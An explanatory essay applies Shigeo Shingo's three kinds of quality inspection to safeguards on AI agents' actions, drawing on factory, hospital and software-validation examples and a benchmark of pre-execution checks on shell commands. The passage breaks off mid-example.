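# Shingo's three kinds of inspection applied to the actions of AI agents

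## Shingo's three kinds of inspection, and the steps of an agent's action

Shigeo Shingo (1909–1990) was a Japanese industrial engineer who consulted for Toyota and many other manufacturers. He divided quality inspection, the comparison of a product with its requirements, into three kinds. Judgment inspection sorts bad products from good ones. Informative inspection sends the inspector's findings back to the process so that later products improve. Source inspection checks that the conditions for a good result hold before a step of the work begins. Shingo argued that only source inspection can eliminate defects.

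An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents run commands, edit files, send emails and change databases, and the people who deploy them set up checks on these actions. Some checks run before an action, some immediately after it, and some days later, when someone reads the logs. Shingo's three kinds of inspection help identify what each check can prevent. He wrote about factories, and later writers applied his method to hospitals and offices. Neither he nor they proposed applying it to agents, so its use here is an interpretation.

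### Judgment, informative and source inspection

Shingo (1986) describes the three kinds of inspection at length in *Zero Quality Control*, a book translated from Japanese. According to the textbook chapter *Shigeo Shingo*, he trained as a mechanical engineer, became a consultant in 1945, took up statistical quality control in his forties and gave it up in the 1970s because he had come to believe that it finds errors too late. By his own account, he at first assumed that judgment inspection was the only kind and that more rigorous inspection would reduce defects.

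Making toast illustrates the three kinds of inspection. Someone who bins the burnt slices and serves the rest is doing judgment inspection, which does nothing to keep the next slice from burning. Someone who sees a burnt slice and turns the dial down is doing informative inspection, which loses one slice but saves the later ones. Someone who checks the dial before pushing the lever down, and lowers it if it is too high, is doing source inspection, which can prevent even the first slice from burning.

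*Identificação de oportunidades de pesquisa sobre sistemas poka-yokes em sistemas de manufatura*, a Brazilian review of poka-yoke research by Vidor and Saurin, explains that judgment inspection in factories usually covers whole lots, late in the process or after it. It keeps faulty items from the customer but doesn't stop the factory from making them. In services, even that protection mostly disappears. The essay *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* points out that judgment inspection of a service can only help the provider make amends, because the customer has already received the bad service. An agent's actions resemble a service in this respect. When an agent deletes a row from a live database, the deletion takes effect without waiting for inspection.

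Informative inspection takes several forms, which differ mainly in how quickly findings reach the people who can use them. Statistical process control, the form Shingo turned against, usually relies on samples. In a successive check, the next station on the line examines each item before working on it. In a self-check, workers examine the results of their own step. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* (zero quality control), explain that Shingo preferred self-checks wherever possible because a worker who sees a bad unit straight after making it may still recognise what changed. Vidor and Saurin add, following Shingo, that people would rather discover their own problems than have others point them out. But even a self-check examines the product, so it can find a problem only after a defect has occurred.

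Source inspection looks at the conditions instead. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening chapter of a guide for hospitals, gives the example of the 3.5-inch computer diskette. The diskette is not square, so it will not go in sideways, and the drive blocks it unless the angled corner is at the front right. If a user inserts it the wrong way, the process stops, and the user needs no training to avoid the error. This is an improvement on glancing at the toaster dial, which works only if someone remembers to do it. Shingo used the term poka-yoke, from the Japanese for mistake-proofing, for a simple device that prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at once. He gives 112 examples, most of which cost less than $100 to put in place. The low cost lets a factory check every item instead of a sample.

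A poka-yoke device can check for errors before or after a step, though it is easy to confuse such devices with source inspection because Shingo promoted the two together. A wire that keeps a welding machine idle until a nut is in place is a form of source inspection, while a dish that lets the worker see a leftover spring after assembly is a form of self-check.

In Shingo's term "source inspection", "source" means the origin of a defect. The term has a different meaning in purchasing, where a buyer's representative visits the supplier's premises to inspect work in progress, and Grout and Downs warn against confusing the two. Readers from software may also think of source code, but source inspection doesn't require reading any code. Reviewing a script before running it may well count as source inspection, because the review comes before the action and the script's contents are among the conditions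 for a good result.

### Errors, defects and the two routes between them

Shingo's case for source inspection depends on the distinction between errors and defects. An error is the wrong act or condition that causes trouble, such as the dial at its highest setting. A defect is the bad result, in this case the black slice. The error comes first, and there is a gap, sometimes a very short one, before the defect appears. Bruce Hamilton, who heads the consultancy GBMP, quotes Shingo as saying that "Mistakes are inevitable", but "the defects that arise from them are not."

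Shingo's claim is more modest than the phrase "zero defects" suggests, because he did not expect people to stop making errors. In a passage from his book that ChampionX's *Improving Quality* reproduces, he says that errors are the one thing nobody can absolutely prevent, and that zero defects requires someone to detect an error and act on it before it becomes a defect.

Figure 4.3 of the book shows two routes by which a process can improve. On the short route, someone catches and corrects an error before it becomes a defect. On the long route, the error goes unnoticed and becomes a defect, which leads to feedback, study and finally action on the cause. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* identifies the short route with source inspection and the long route with informative inspection. Both routes end in action on a cause, but the long one produces at least one defect per lesson, plus any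 others made while people work out what went wrong. Judgment inspection alone completes neither route because it only sorts good products from defective ones.

Writers on mistake-proofing have not always distinguished errors from defects. Vidor and Saurin collected 19 published definitions of poka-yoke and found that 73% mention preventing defects or detecting errors without separating the two concepts. They consider this a practical problem because a device that detects errors prevents defects, while one that detects defects can only react to them.

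Shingo is also usually credited with dividing source inspection according to where the cause lies. Vertical source inspection looks for the cause in earlier processes. For example, if toast burns because the bakery has started cutting thinner slices, vertical inspection would check the bakery. Horizontal source inspection looks for causes within the process itself, such as the dial. This division is less well documented in accounts of his method than the three kinds of inspection, and neither Grout and Downs nor Vidor and Saurin include it in their descriptions of the kinds. Vidor and Saurin do report advice that applies at least the vertical idea. It says that a factory should consider how its processes affect one another before installing source inspection, because it may need checks where it makes the parts but not where it assembles them.

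### One agent action in five stages

Applying this to an agent requires defining the steps of its action. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer support requests, and a customer named Ana Reis asks the shop to erase her data. The database holds two customers with that name. Record 4417 is hers, and record 4471 belongs to a stranger. A single action by the agent goes through five stages.

1. Conditions in the world. Before the agent does anything, certain facts hold: which records exist, who sent the request, whether an unpaid order hangs on the account, whether a backup exists, what the agent's database account has permission to do.
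2. The model's proposal. The model writes a tool call, the structured request by which an agent asks software to do something. In this case it writes a request to delete record 4471. Until software acts on it, this is a proposed call, and it is only text.
3. Execution. The database software receives the call and removes the record.
4. The resulting state. The stranger's record is gone, perhaps with an order history attached. Ana's record, which she wanted erased, is still there.
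5. The log. The system writes an entry with the time, the call and the account that made it.

For an agent, a defect is an unwanted change in the world outside the model, so it appears at the fourth stage. The error is the wrong number in the proposed call, and it may have an earlier cause, such as a search function that returns only the first match for a name. The log entry can be accurate even when the deletion was a mistake.

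A horizontal source inspection would come right before the deletion and compare the email address on record 4471 with the address that sent the request. A vertical source inspection would check the earlier search, before the model relies on it, to make sure it returns every customer called Ana Reis with enough detail to tell them apart.

The split between proposal and execution also matches an older way of describing human action. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* divides an action into forming an intention and carrying it out, and borrows two terms from the psychologist Donald Norman. A slip is a correct intention carried out badly, while a mistake, in Norman's narrow sense, is a wrong intention. Mistake-proofing generally requires someone to know the correct intention well before the action, so the chapter concludes that Shingo's method works better on slips than on mistakes.

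The same holds for the shop's agent. If the model understood Ana's request but swapped two digits of the record number, checking the record against her email address catches the error. But if she only wanted to stop receiving the newsletter and the model concluded that she wanted her account erased, the deletion is a defect even though the record number is right, the email address matches, and the call is well formed.

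The textbook chapter on Shingo raises a similar but more general objection, listing among the weaknesses of his approach that source inspection "works effectively only in manufacturing processes". It argues that administrative work depends on passing meaning from one person to another, which no system can guarantee, whereas the form of a message is fairly easy to transmit reliably. This objection applies directly to agents, because they take their instructions in ordinary language, but it affects some checks more than others. Before every deletion, software can check that the record belongs to the sender of the request by matching two strings. Checking that Ana wants the record gone is harder because it depends on what she meant. The shop can sometimes turn the harder check into the easier kind, for example by sending her a confirmation link and letting the deletion run only after she has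 clicked it. Where this isn't possible, a check before execution can cover the form of the action and leave its purpose unexamined.

### Three questions that classify a safeguard

Given the five stages, three questions are enough to place most checks.

1. Which step's defect is at stake?
2. Does the check run before that step changes anything?
3. Does the finding go back to the cause, or does it only sort?

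A check is source inspection of a step if it examines the conditions for that step before the step changes anything. A check that runs afterwards is informative inspection if its finding is fed back to whatever caused the defect, and judgment inspection if it only separates good results from bad.

Here the step is execution and the defect is the loss of the stranger's record. Software that compares email addresses before the deletion does source inspection. A query that runs right after the deletion, finds Ana's record still in place and returns that result to the model does informative inspection. It is a self-check if the same agent runs it and a successive check if a second agent does. A weekly script that lists wrongful deletions so that staff can restore the records does judgment inspection. If an engineer uses the same list to repair the search function, the unchanged script becomes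 part of an informative inspection.

So the third question is partly about people and their habits, and looking at the safeguard alone does not always answer it. Grout and Downs make a similar point about Shingo's own system. Shingo held that the purpose of inspection is to improve the process, but in their view, whether anyone takes corrective action depends on the attitude and commitment of managers and workers, which no approach to quality management provides by itself.

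Warnings need care under the second question. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* ranks a device's possible responses from most to least preferred: forcing the right action, shutting the process down, giving a warning, and giving a sensory cue such as a sound. Warnings and cues let the process continue. A warning before a deletion comes at the same point as source inspection, but it prevents the defect only if someone heeds it before the deletion happens. If an agent works at night with nobody watching, people will probably see a warning written to a log file only when they read the log, after the deletion.

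Some safeguards are not inspections. The hospital guide cites a scheme by Tsuda that places Shingo's informative and source inspection between two other approaches, arranging the work environment so that mistakes are less likely and limiting the influence of mistakes. Giving an agent no deletion tool is an example of the first, and keeping deleted database records recoverable for thirty days is an example of the second. The three questions do not apply to either safeguard, because neither examines anything. They also do not apply to an instruction telling the agent to be careful with customer data. Grout and Downs describe poka-yoke devices as an alternative to that sort of exhortation.

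### The two readings of a proposed call

The first question matters most when a check examines a proposed call, because the call is both the output of the model's step and an input to the execution step.

Suppose the shop installs a gate that holds every deletion call and compares the email addresses. This is judgment inspection of the model's step, because the model has already written the wrong number and the gate sorts its finished calls into those that may pass and those that may not. The same comparison is source inspection for the execution step, because it happens while every record is still in place and tests a condition that a good deletion depends on. Both descriptions are correct, since they apply to different steps.

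This ambiguity already existed in factories. In a successive check, a worker examines the part that arrives from the previous station. Shingo counts this as informative inspection because it checks the previous station's work and the finding goes back there. But the worker does it before starting the next operation, so it also checks the conditions for that operation.

Whether an inspection counts as source inspection depends on the step at which the harm occurs. Without that rule, the double reading would make the classification worthless, because every output is an input to something, and even an inspector at the loading dock would be doing source inspection of the shipping. When that inspector rejects a part, the customer is safe, but the factory has already used steel and labour on it, and the defective part is itself the loss that Shingo wanted to avoid. Rejecting a tool call wastes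 only a little computing and causes some delay. Writing the call changed nothing outside the model, so the defect that matters for an agent arises at execution, and a gate before execution can stop the call before that defect occurs.

A gate that refuses bad calls without explanation leaves the model as likely as before to write another, and the gate may miss the next one. If the refusal includes the reason, that record 4471 has a different email address from the one on the request, the model can search again and propose 4417. The gate then serves as informative inspection of the model's step as well as source inspection of the deletion. The shop has completed Shingo's short route, because the error has led to a correction and both customers' records are as they should be.

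## The factory cases, and whether only checks before a step can prevent defects

Shingo based his case for source inspection on factory examples, and factories are a good place to test it because they keep counts of defects. He held that checking before a step is the only way to reach zero defects, but it may instead be the best of several ways to get close to zero.

### The spring dish and the weld nut

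In one of Shingo's early examples, which Grout and Downs retell, workers assembled a product with two push buttons and sometimes forgot one of the two springs that go under the buttons. Under the improved procedure, the worker counts two springs into a small dish, assembles the product and then looks at the dish. If a spring is left, a button is missing its spring, and the worker can correct that at once.

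Looking at the dish takes almost no effort, but it is a self-check and not source inspection, because the worker looks after the assembly. By then, a forgotten spring has already made the product defective. The dish makes that defect easy to repair, but Grout and Downs still prefer to have no defect to repair. Counting out the two springs beforehand doesn't change the classification, because it only sets up the later check, and the worker can still forget one.

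For the weld nut, Grout and Downs quote a 1987 account by L. J. Ricard of General Motors. A machine welded nuts to sheet-metal panels so that workers could later bolt parts to the car. It fed the nuts in underneath the panel, where the operator could not see them, and when the feeder jammed, the machine went through its cycle anyway. Sometimes nobody noticed a missing nut until the car body was complete and a worker tried to bolt a part on, which could mean a major repair. GM's engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it that could touch only the nut. The machine then ran only if a nut completed the circuit.

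This is source inspection, because it tests a condition for a good weld before welding. The feeder still jams, but the jam no longer causes a panel to have a missing nut. Someone still has to clear the feeder, and the machine will keep stopping if nobody investigates why it jams.

The devices also differ in how strongly they respond. The dish gives the worker something to notice, while the electrode shuts the process down, which *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* ranks well above a cue. The strength of the response does not affect which kind of inspection each device performs. A lamp that lit up when the nut was missing but let the machine weld anyway would still be source inspection, and a dish with a sensor that stopped the line until someone emptied it would still be a self-check.

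Each device catches few kinds of defect. The wire detects metal, so a nut of the wrong size would presumably pass. The dish reveals a forgotten spring but not a crooked one, and if the worker counts out only one spring, the dish ends up empty even though a spring is missing. A factory needs a great many devices to get near zero defects this way.

### A month without defects

Shingo's main evidence that a factory can reach zero defects comes from 1977, when an assembly process making 30,000 units a month went a month without a defect. The trade site Six Sigma Daily, quoting his book, places this at the Shizuoka plant of Matsushita Electric's washing-machine division. Shingo had believed for some twenty years that statistical quality control was the high point of the field, and he wrote that the result "freed me completely from the spell of statistical quality control."

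The figure is impressive, but it is weak evidence on its own. It comes from the man whose method it supports, and it covers one process for one month. If each washing machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect, the process would produce three defects in an average month, and about one month in twenty would have none by luck. At 1 in 30,000, more than a third of months would have none. So the result suggests a defect rate below about 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. Six Sigma Daily also doesn't mention where the plant counted defects, so the total might not include faults that workers spotted and fixed on the line.

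There is some evidence for that possibility. Norman Bodek, Shingo's American publisher, asked Shingo to take him to the best factory in Japan and ended up at Matsushita's washing-machine plant in Shizuoka. Bodek's *The Best Factory in the World* describes many poka-yoke devices that the employees had invented, each with a card giving its purpose and inventor. It also describes an operator finding a defect during his visit. The whole line stopped, and supervisors and workers fixed the problem within minutes. Bodek gives no date for the visit, so it has no direct bearing on the 1977 figure, but it does show that a plant full of such devices still made defects and depended on people to catch them afterwards.

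Other cases include before-and-after figures. *Design Issues, Caveats, and Limitations*, a later chapter of the same hospital guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a system for filling customers' orders from bins of parts. A light marks each bin the worker should pick from, an alarm sounds if a hand enters the wrong one, and the packing station will not run until every light is off. Omitted parts fell from 400 to 2 per million.

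The chapter also covers a training centre where students with cognitive impairments assembled fuel-filter clamps for car makers. Between 35% and 70% of their clamps were acceptable before the centre built a fixture that made mistakes difficult. Afterwards accuracy approached 100%, output rose from about 62 clamps per student-hour to about 167, and the customer returned none of the first 100,000. Neither case reached zero defects. In the other case, omissions fell by 99.5%, to 2 per million, and the training centre's customer may not have returned every defective clamp.

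### Why Shingo said "only"

Shingo rules out the alternatives one at a time, starting with judgment inspection, which sorts good products from defective ones. One chapter of his book is titled "Inspections Don't Reduce Defects", and for judgment inspection this is true by definition, however strict the inspector is.

He then turns to sampling. In statistical process control, an inspector measures a few units at intervals, plots the results on a control chart, and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the average. Grout and Downs report that Shingo's main objection was that such inspection is intermittent, so some defects get through. The objection is strongest when errors are rare. If a line makes one defect in 10,000 units and the inspector looks at one unit in twenty, a defect will appear in the sample about once in 200,000 units, by which time the line has made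 about twenty defects. Shingo also complained that the charts only hold defects at their current level. A process that steadily spoils 1% of its output stays within its limits, so the chart doesn't prompt an investigation.

Shingo also thought that even where inspectors sent their findings back, the feedback and correction came too slowly to be fully effective. A cause keeps producing defects until somebody removes it. His answer was successive checks, in which the next station examines every part. The finding then goes back within minutes, provided that few parts are waiting between the stations. If a hundred parts are in the queue, the next worker discovers a fault a hundred parts late. Self-checks are faster still. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* extends the same concern to offices, recommending short daily meetings while yesterday's errors are still fresh in people's minds.

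Shingo still ranked both of these checks below source inspection. Grout and Downs say they are needed when source inspection is impossible, or when people do not yet understand the process well enough to design one. Shingo ranked them lower because even the fastest self-check catches a defect only after it has been made, so only a check on causes can bring defects to zero. The publisher's summary of the book makes the same argument, but it names source inspection and mistake-proofing devices together as "the only method".

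Some of these steps don't support the word "only". Gaps between samples and slow feedback are faults of a particular practice, and Shingo's own successive checks and self-checks largely fix them. The remaining step is that feedback requires a defect to have occurred. If that is right, informative inspection can never reduce defects to exactly zero. This doesn't show that source inspection leaves fewer defects in a real factory, because no real pre-check covers everything.

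### Counting the defects

In an invented example, a factory makes 10,000 units and would make an error on 1% of them, so 100 would be defective if nobody intervened.

Sorting leaves the number of defects made at 100, however many of them the inspectors keep from customers.

If the factory has a pre-check that covers 90 of the 100 errors and misses 1% of those, all 10 uncovered errors become defects, as do an average of 0.9 covered errors.

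Finally, suppose there is no pre-check and all the errors come from five recurring causes, each of which spoils 0.2% of units. Staff notice the first defect from each cause and correct the cause 200 units later. On average, each cause produces 0.4 more defects during those 200 units.

| What the factory does | Calculation | Defects made |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alone | 10,000 × 1% | 100 |
| Pre-check covering 90% of errors, missing 1% of those | 10 + 0.9 | about 11 |
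| Feedback on five recurring causes, with a delay of 200 units | 5 × (1 + 0.4) | 7 |

Contrary to Shingo's ranking, feedback does better than this pre-check over a long run, because it permanently removes causes while the pre-check keeps letting through the same share of errors. Over 100,000 units, the pre-check would leave about 109 defects and feedback would leave 7. Over 1,000 units, the pre-check does better, leaving about 1 defect compared with about 6 for feedback, because even in a short run most of the causes produce a defect before feedback can remove them.

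The result also depends heavily on the assumption that causes recur. Suppose half of the 100 errors are one-off lapses, each with a cause that never returns. Feedback can't prevent these, so all 50 become defects. The recurring half adds about 6, for a total of 56. The pre-check still leaves 11, as long as it covers lapses as well as it covers the rest. The weld nut and spring dish cases differ in this way. A feeder with a worn part will keep jamming until someone replaces the part, but when a worker forgets a spring, there may be no cause to fix beyond ordinary forgetfulness.

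Neither method reaches zero defects with these numbers. The pre-check would have to cover every error and never miss one. With full coverage and the same 1% miss rate, it would leave one defect. Feedback with no delay would leave five, one for each cause. Shingo is therefore right that only a check before the step could prevent every defect if it worked perfectly, but his claim is wrong if it is taken to mean that such a check leaves fewer defects in every factory.

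Which of these matters more depends on how much harm a first defect does. A factory can scrap five panels, but an online shop is in a worse position if its staff find all the causes only after its agent has deleted five strangers' records, unless it can restore them.

In practice the methods work together, since people often learn from a defect what to check beforehand. GM's engineers presumably put a wire in the electrode because they had seen cars with missing nuts. In the table's example, suppose the 10 errors the pre-check doesn't cover share one cause, and staff correct it 200 units after its first defect. That cause then produces 1.2 defects instead of 10, and the total falls from about 11 to about 2. John Grout, one of the tutorial's two writers, describes a routine like this in the Lean Blog interview *Professor John Grout, A Deep Dive On Mistake Proofing And Lean*. When a control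 chart shows something unusual, he would have people find out why, identify the condition that failed, and test that condition before each run from then on.

### Where control charts do better

Grout read Shingo's book in 1991, when he was about to teach a course on statistical quality control, and had to work out whether Shingo or the statistical approach was right. He now works mostly on mistake-proofing, but he thinks Shingo was wrong to treat every defect as a sign that the process needed correcting. This confuses tolerance limits, which show whether a part will function, with control limits, which show whether a result is unusual for that process. Ordinary variation can produce an occasional bad part, and adjusting the machine after each one may make matters worse.

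If a machine's output varies at random around the right value, with tolerances at three standard deviations on either side, about 27 units in 10,000 fall outside the tolerances. If the operator corrects the setting after every unit by the full amount of that unit's deviation, each new unit carries its own random deviation plus the reverse of the previous one. By a standard result in statistics, this doubles the variance, and about 340 units in 10,000 fall outside. The table above assumes that staff find the true cause and fix it. Quick feedback would do harm if the operator used it to adjust for random variation, and the self-check, which gives the fastest feedback, also gives the most opportunities to do so.

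For results that are either right or wrong, such as a nut that is there or missing, Grout and Downs regard Shingo's checks after the step as a special case of statistical control. For results that people measure, such as the diameter of a hole, they find Shingo's checks less effective than control charts. A chart of the diameters can show the holes growing while every part is still good, whereas a gauge that only accepts or rejects parts gives no warning until one fails.

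Grout would investigate when a part crosses a control limit, even if it is still within tolerance, and he would like to solve the problem "without ever making a defect", ideally with the machine still running. This is informative inspection, because it examines the product and sends the finding back, but it doesn't require a defect first. This weakens Shingo's argument, which depends on the claim that feedback always needs a defect. That claim holds for yes-or-no errors but fails for gradual drift in something people can measure.

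For human slips, however, Shingo's approach has the advantage over statistical methods. Grout puts people's error rate at perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and says that statistics handles such rare events badly. When a worker forgets a spring, nothing about the springs installed earlier would have predicted it.

Later writers have mostly treated the approaches as complements. An article for industrial engineers, IISE's *When to Use Statistics, One-Piece Flow, or Mistake-Proofing to Improve Quality*, calls mistake-proofing powerful but only one component of quality assurance, alongside testing, failure analysis and external audits. *The limited role of statistical quality control in a zero-defect environment* (1990) concludes that statistical control needs source inspection, self-checks and poka-yoke to supplement it. Grout and Downs also recommend combining methods, using statistical control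 to find an unusual cause and source inspection to keep it from coming back.

### Knowing the right action in advance

Every pre-check in these examples compares the actual situation with a known right answer, such as that a panel needs a nut or that an order needs the parts on its list. The method therefore suits slips better than wrong intentions. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* suggests that Shingo's translator might have called it "slip-proofing" if he had read Norman's work on the difference.

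The chapter adds a finer division from the psychologists Jens Rasmussen and James Reason. People do routine tasks, such as lighting a stove burner, on autopilot. They handle familiar problems by stored rules, such as taking a pot off the heat when it boils over. They reason things out only when a situation is new, such as when they have to work out why a burner stays cold. Errors on autopilot correspond to slips, so they are the natural target for a device. When someone is reasoning about a new situation, the designer of the device usually doesn't know the right action either.

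Designers can sometimes get round this by having the person who knows the right action record it in advance. Grout's example is preventing surgery on the wrong part of the body. Under the universal protocol, the patient signs where the cut should go, and the surgical team stops before the operation to agree on what it is about to do. If the surgeon cuts only through a signature, the signature works as a source inspection. Some patients write "no" on the other arm instead, which Grout considers useless because it wouldn't stop the team from removing an appendix by mistake. A signature can keep a surgeon from operating on the wrong arm, but it can't show that the arm never needed surgery.

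Grout also stresses that mistake-proofing depends on local knowledge. Companies used to pay him to explain how to mistake-proof their processes, and he told them he didn't know, because he lacked their detailed knowledge of the work. A pre-check that works in one plant may be no use in another.

### Outside the factory

*Shigeo Shingo* takes its objection that source inspection works only in manufacturing from a list by the management writer Flood, but gives its own reasons for it. Food production depends on temperature, humidity, soil and crop disease, which no company fully controls. The food industry has its own system for controlling hazards at critical points, which resembles Shingo's, yet an outbreak of E. coli food poisoning in Scotland still killed several people in 1996. In offices, people copy information by hand, and according to the chapter, a competent typist normally gets two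 keystrokes in a hundred wrong.

These reasons differ in strength. Nobody can control the weather, but source inspection requires only that someone test a condition, and a farmer can measure the soil temperature before sowing. Typing errors are slips, which the method handles well. Software that rejects an account number with an impossible digit guards against a clerk's slips as the wire guards against a welder's. The order-picking system, which sharply cut omissions, dealt with a task much closer to office work than to machining. The chapter itself cites Gilbert, who thinks that poka-yoke applies equally to administration. Only the objection about meaning still stands, because no check on the form of a message can settle what it means.

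The chapter also warns that mistake-proofing in a service business may lead to more checking and paperwork, which raises costs, slows the service and becomes procedure that nobody questions. A wire in an electrode adds no work for the operator, but a form adds work for the clerk who must fill it in before each transaction.

### When the device fails

In January 2002 hospital staff gave two women nitrous oxide instead of oxygen during routine heart procedures in the same room, and both died. AHRQ explains that the hospital's gas regulators had pins to prevent this. An oxygen regulator had pins at 12 and 6 o'clock and a nitrous oxide regulator had them at 12 and 7, so neither should have fitted the other's outlet. But one pin on the oxygen regulator had broken off, and someone plugged the regulator into the nitrous oxide outlet.

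Reason calls a fault like the broken pin a latent error. It has no effect until someone needs the device, and until then nobody has cause to notice it. He warns that systems with a lot of automatic error detection are especially prone to such faults.

AHRQ still considers the devices worthwhile and supports this with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate causes into the probability of a harmful event. In its example, harm requires both an original error and a failed mistake-proofing device. The device fails 1% of the time, and the chance of harm is 0.05%, about a hundredth of what it would be without the device. These figures imply a 5% chance of the original error.

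Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are unrelated, but in the oxygen case they may not have been. AHRQ speculates that staff tolerated an obstructed view of the outlet, and paid less attention to labels and colours, because they trusted the pins. It compares them to drivers who go faster in bad weather because their cars have anti-lock brakes. By the fault tree's numbers, even if trust in the device made people choose the wrong outlet every time, harm would occur in 1% of cases instead of 5%. The more serious problem is that a broken pin stays broken, so an average failure rate of 1% may mean that one regulator in a hundred gives no protection to any patient until someone finds the fault.

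Part of the remedy is to design devices that fail safely. The air brakes on a lorry engage when they lose pressure. AHRQ suggests a gas connector that opens the flow only when its pins press something, so a missing pin would stop the gas. The weld-nut electrode appears to fail safely only in some cases. If its wire snapped, no current would flow and the machine would stop. If the insulation wore through and the wire touched the electrode, current might flow without a nut, and the machine would again run with the nut missing.

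Devices also raise false alarms, and checking every unit produces more of them than sampling does. Suppose the pre-check in the earlier arithmetic wrongly flags 1% of good units. Over 10,000 units, it would stop the line about 99 times for good units and 89 times for real errors. An inspector who checked one unit in twenty with the same false-positive rate would raise about five false alarms. AHRQ warns that staff may be unable to investigate so many alarms properly. It also expects people to work around any device that slows them down, citing an informal survey of manufacturing workers who had table saws at home. Most had removed the blade guard because it got in the way.

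## Validating shell commands and file edits before they run

GM's wire tested for a nut and kept the welding machine idle when there wasn't one. Software can similarly test an agent's proposed call and refuse to run it if the test fails. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how much such tests catch in shell commands (lines of text that tell a computer to run a program) and edits to source files. These actions make up much of what coding agents do. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* traces the company's coding agent, Claude Code, back to a command tool and a text editor.

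### Success, clean failure and silent failure

Althoubi distinguishes three outcomes. A success has the intended effect. A clean failure has no effect, and the agent learns that it failed. A silent failure has the wrong effect and raises no error. Suppose the shop's agent has to delete record 4417. If it asks for record "44l7", with a letter in place of the 1, the database reports an error and the agent can try again. If it asks for 4471, the database deletes someone else's record and reports success.

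Silent failures are hard to count because people usually find failures through error messages or failed tests. Althoubi therefore defines the correct effect before anything runs. For a file edit, the experiment first creates the finished file, then uses it to derive an instruction that should produce that file. It then disturbs the place where the edit belongs, for example by inserting a line above it, and applies the instruction. If the result differs from the intended file and nothing reports an error, the trial counts as a silent failure.

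Silent failures are also hard to repair. Software commonly protects files through rollback, saving a copy before an action and restoring it if something goes wrong. Althoubi points out that rollback starts only when someone or something observes an error, and a silent failure produces none. Tests that run after an edit can catch a silent failure only if they exercise the damaged part of the file.

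An agent may do a good deal more work after making an error before the error shows. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, where a step is one round of reasoning and one action, but it took until about step 16 for half of them to show any outward sign of it. Undoing one step at that point would restore files that already contain the error. The agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the timing may differ for newer ones.

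### Three checks on a shell command

Althoubi's software makes three checks on a command before it runs.

1. Syntax. Bash, the program that interprets the command, can parse it without executing it and report whether it is well formed.
2. Existence. A standard utility called `which` looks for the named program on the machine.
3. Flags. Flags are options such as `-r` or `--color` that change what a program does. The software extracts a list of each program's flags from its help text and manual, and compares the command with the list.

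The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid and come from tldr, a hand-maintained collection of example commands. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors into valid commands, with 1,986 commands per error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long flag (two dashes and a word) or an invalid short flag.

With all three checks, the software catches 95.8% of the invalid commands (its recall) and wrongly flags 10.0% of the valid ones (its false-positive rate). Other combinations of checks improve one rate but worsen the other.

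| Checks in use | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and existence | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, existence and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and existence checks together catch half of the invalid commands and flag no valid ones. They catch half because the benchmark uses four equally common kinds of damage and these checks look for two of them. An agent that rarely gets a program's name wrong but often invents flags would benefit much less.

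The perfect score on those two kinds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tools labelled the errors and checked for them. `which` did both for missing programs, and Bash's parser did both for syntax, so these checks could hardly miss, although Althoubi describes the labelling tests as independent of the checks. The labels for invalid flags came from help text and manuals, as does the flag check's own list. The false positives are more informative, because people wrote the valid commands for another purpose.

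The flag check produced all 198 false positives, each of them a real flag that the software had failed to extract. For example, the search program `grep` accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, but a list built from its help text may lack the British spelling. The software could extract no flags for 8.9% of the programs. It lets commands that use those programs through, which largely explains why it misses about 8% of invalid flags.

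Flags with one dash and several letters are the most ambiguous. In `tar -xvf` the letters are three separate flags, while in `find . -name` they form one word. If the check abstains on flags like these, letting them through without a verdict, the false-positive rate falls from 10.0% to 7.0%. Recall doesn't change, because none of the artificial errors has this form. In real use, abstaining probably lowers recall, since the check would miss a typo like `find . -nmae`.

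Even a 7.0% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most commands are valid. Four in five commands in the benchmark are invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If 50 of an agent's next 1,000 commands were invalid, with the same mix of errors as in the benchmark, the full check would catch about 48 of them and raise 95 false alarms. With abstention, it would catch the same 48 and raise about 67 false alarms. The syntax and existence checks alone would catch 25 and raise none.

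Althoubi's gate blocks a command only when it fails the syntax or existence check, and warns about a suspicious flag without stopping the command. The warning comes too late to prevent an error if the agent receives it with the command's output.

Once the software has stored a program's flags, the three checks take a median of 2.55 milliseconds and need no language model. Reading the help text for the first time takes longer, up to 2.85 seconds in 95% of cases. The checks take so little time and computing that, as with Shingo's inexpensive devices, there's no reason to check only a sample.

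It is less clear how much harm the checks prevent. If an agent names a program that doesn't exist, Bash reports an error and nothing happens. Most programs likewise reject a flag they don't recognise. In these cases the command would have failed harmlessly anyway, and the check only catches it earlier. The benchmark measures how well the checks recognise invalid commands, but not how often those commands would have failed silently.

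The syntax check has a clearer benefit when a command spans several lines. Suppose the first line deletes an old backup and the second, which should make a new one, has an unclosed quotation mark. Bash executes a script as it reads it, so it would delete the old backup before reaching the error. Parsing both lines first catches the error before Bash deletes anything.

The syntax check examines only the text the model wrote, so it judges the proposal, even though it runs before execution and can protect that step. The existence check examines whether a program is installed on the machine, which is a condition in the world, so it is source inspection in the strict sense. The flag check falls between the two because it compares the command with a description of the program, and that description is sometimes incomplete.

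### A line number that has gone stale

How a file edit identifies its target matters a great deal. Suppose the shop's agent also maintains the shop's code. It reads a Python file in which lines 40 to 52 hold a function that pays refunds. Line 39 is `@staff_only`, a marker that restricts the function to employees. The agent writes a better version of the function and proposes to replace lines 40 to 52 with it.

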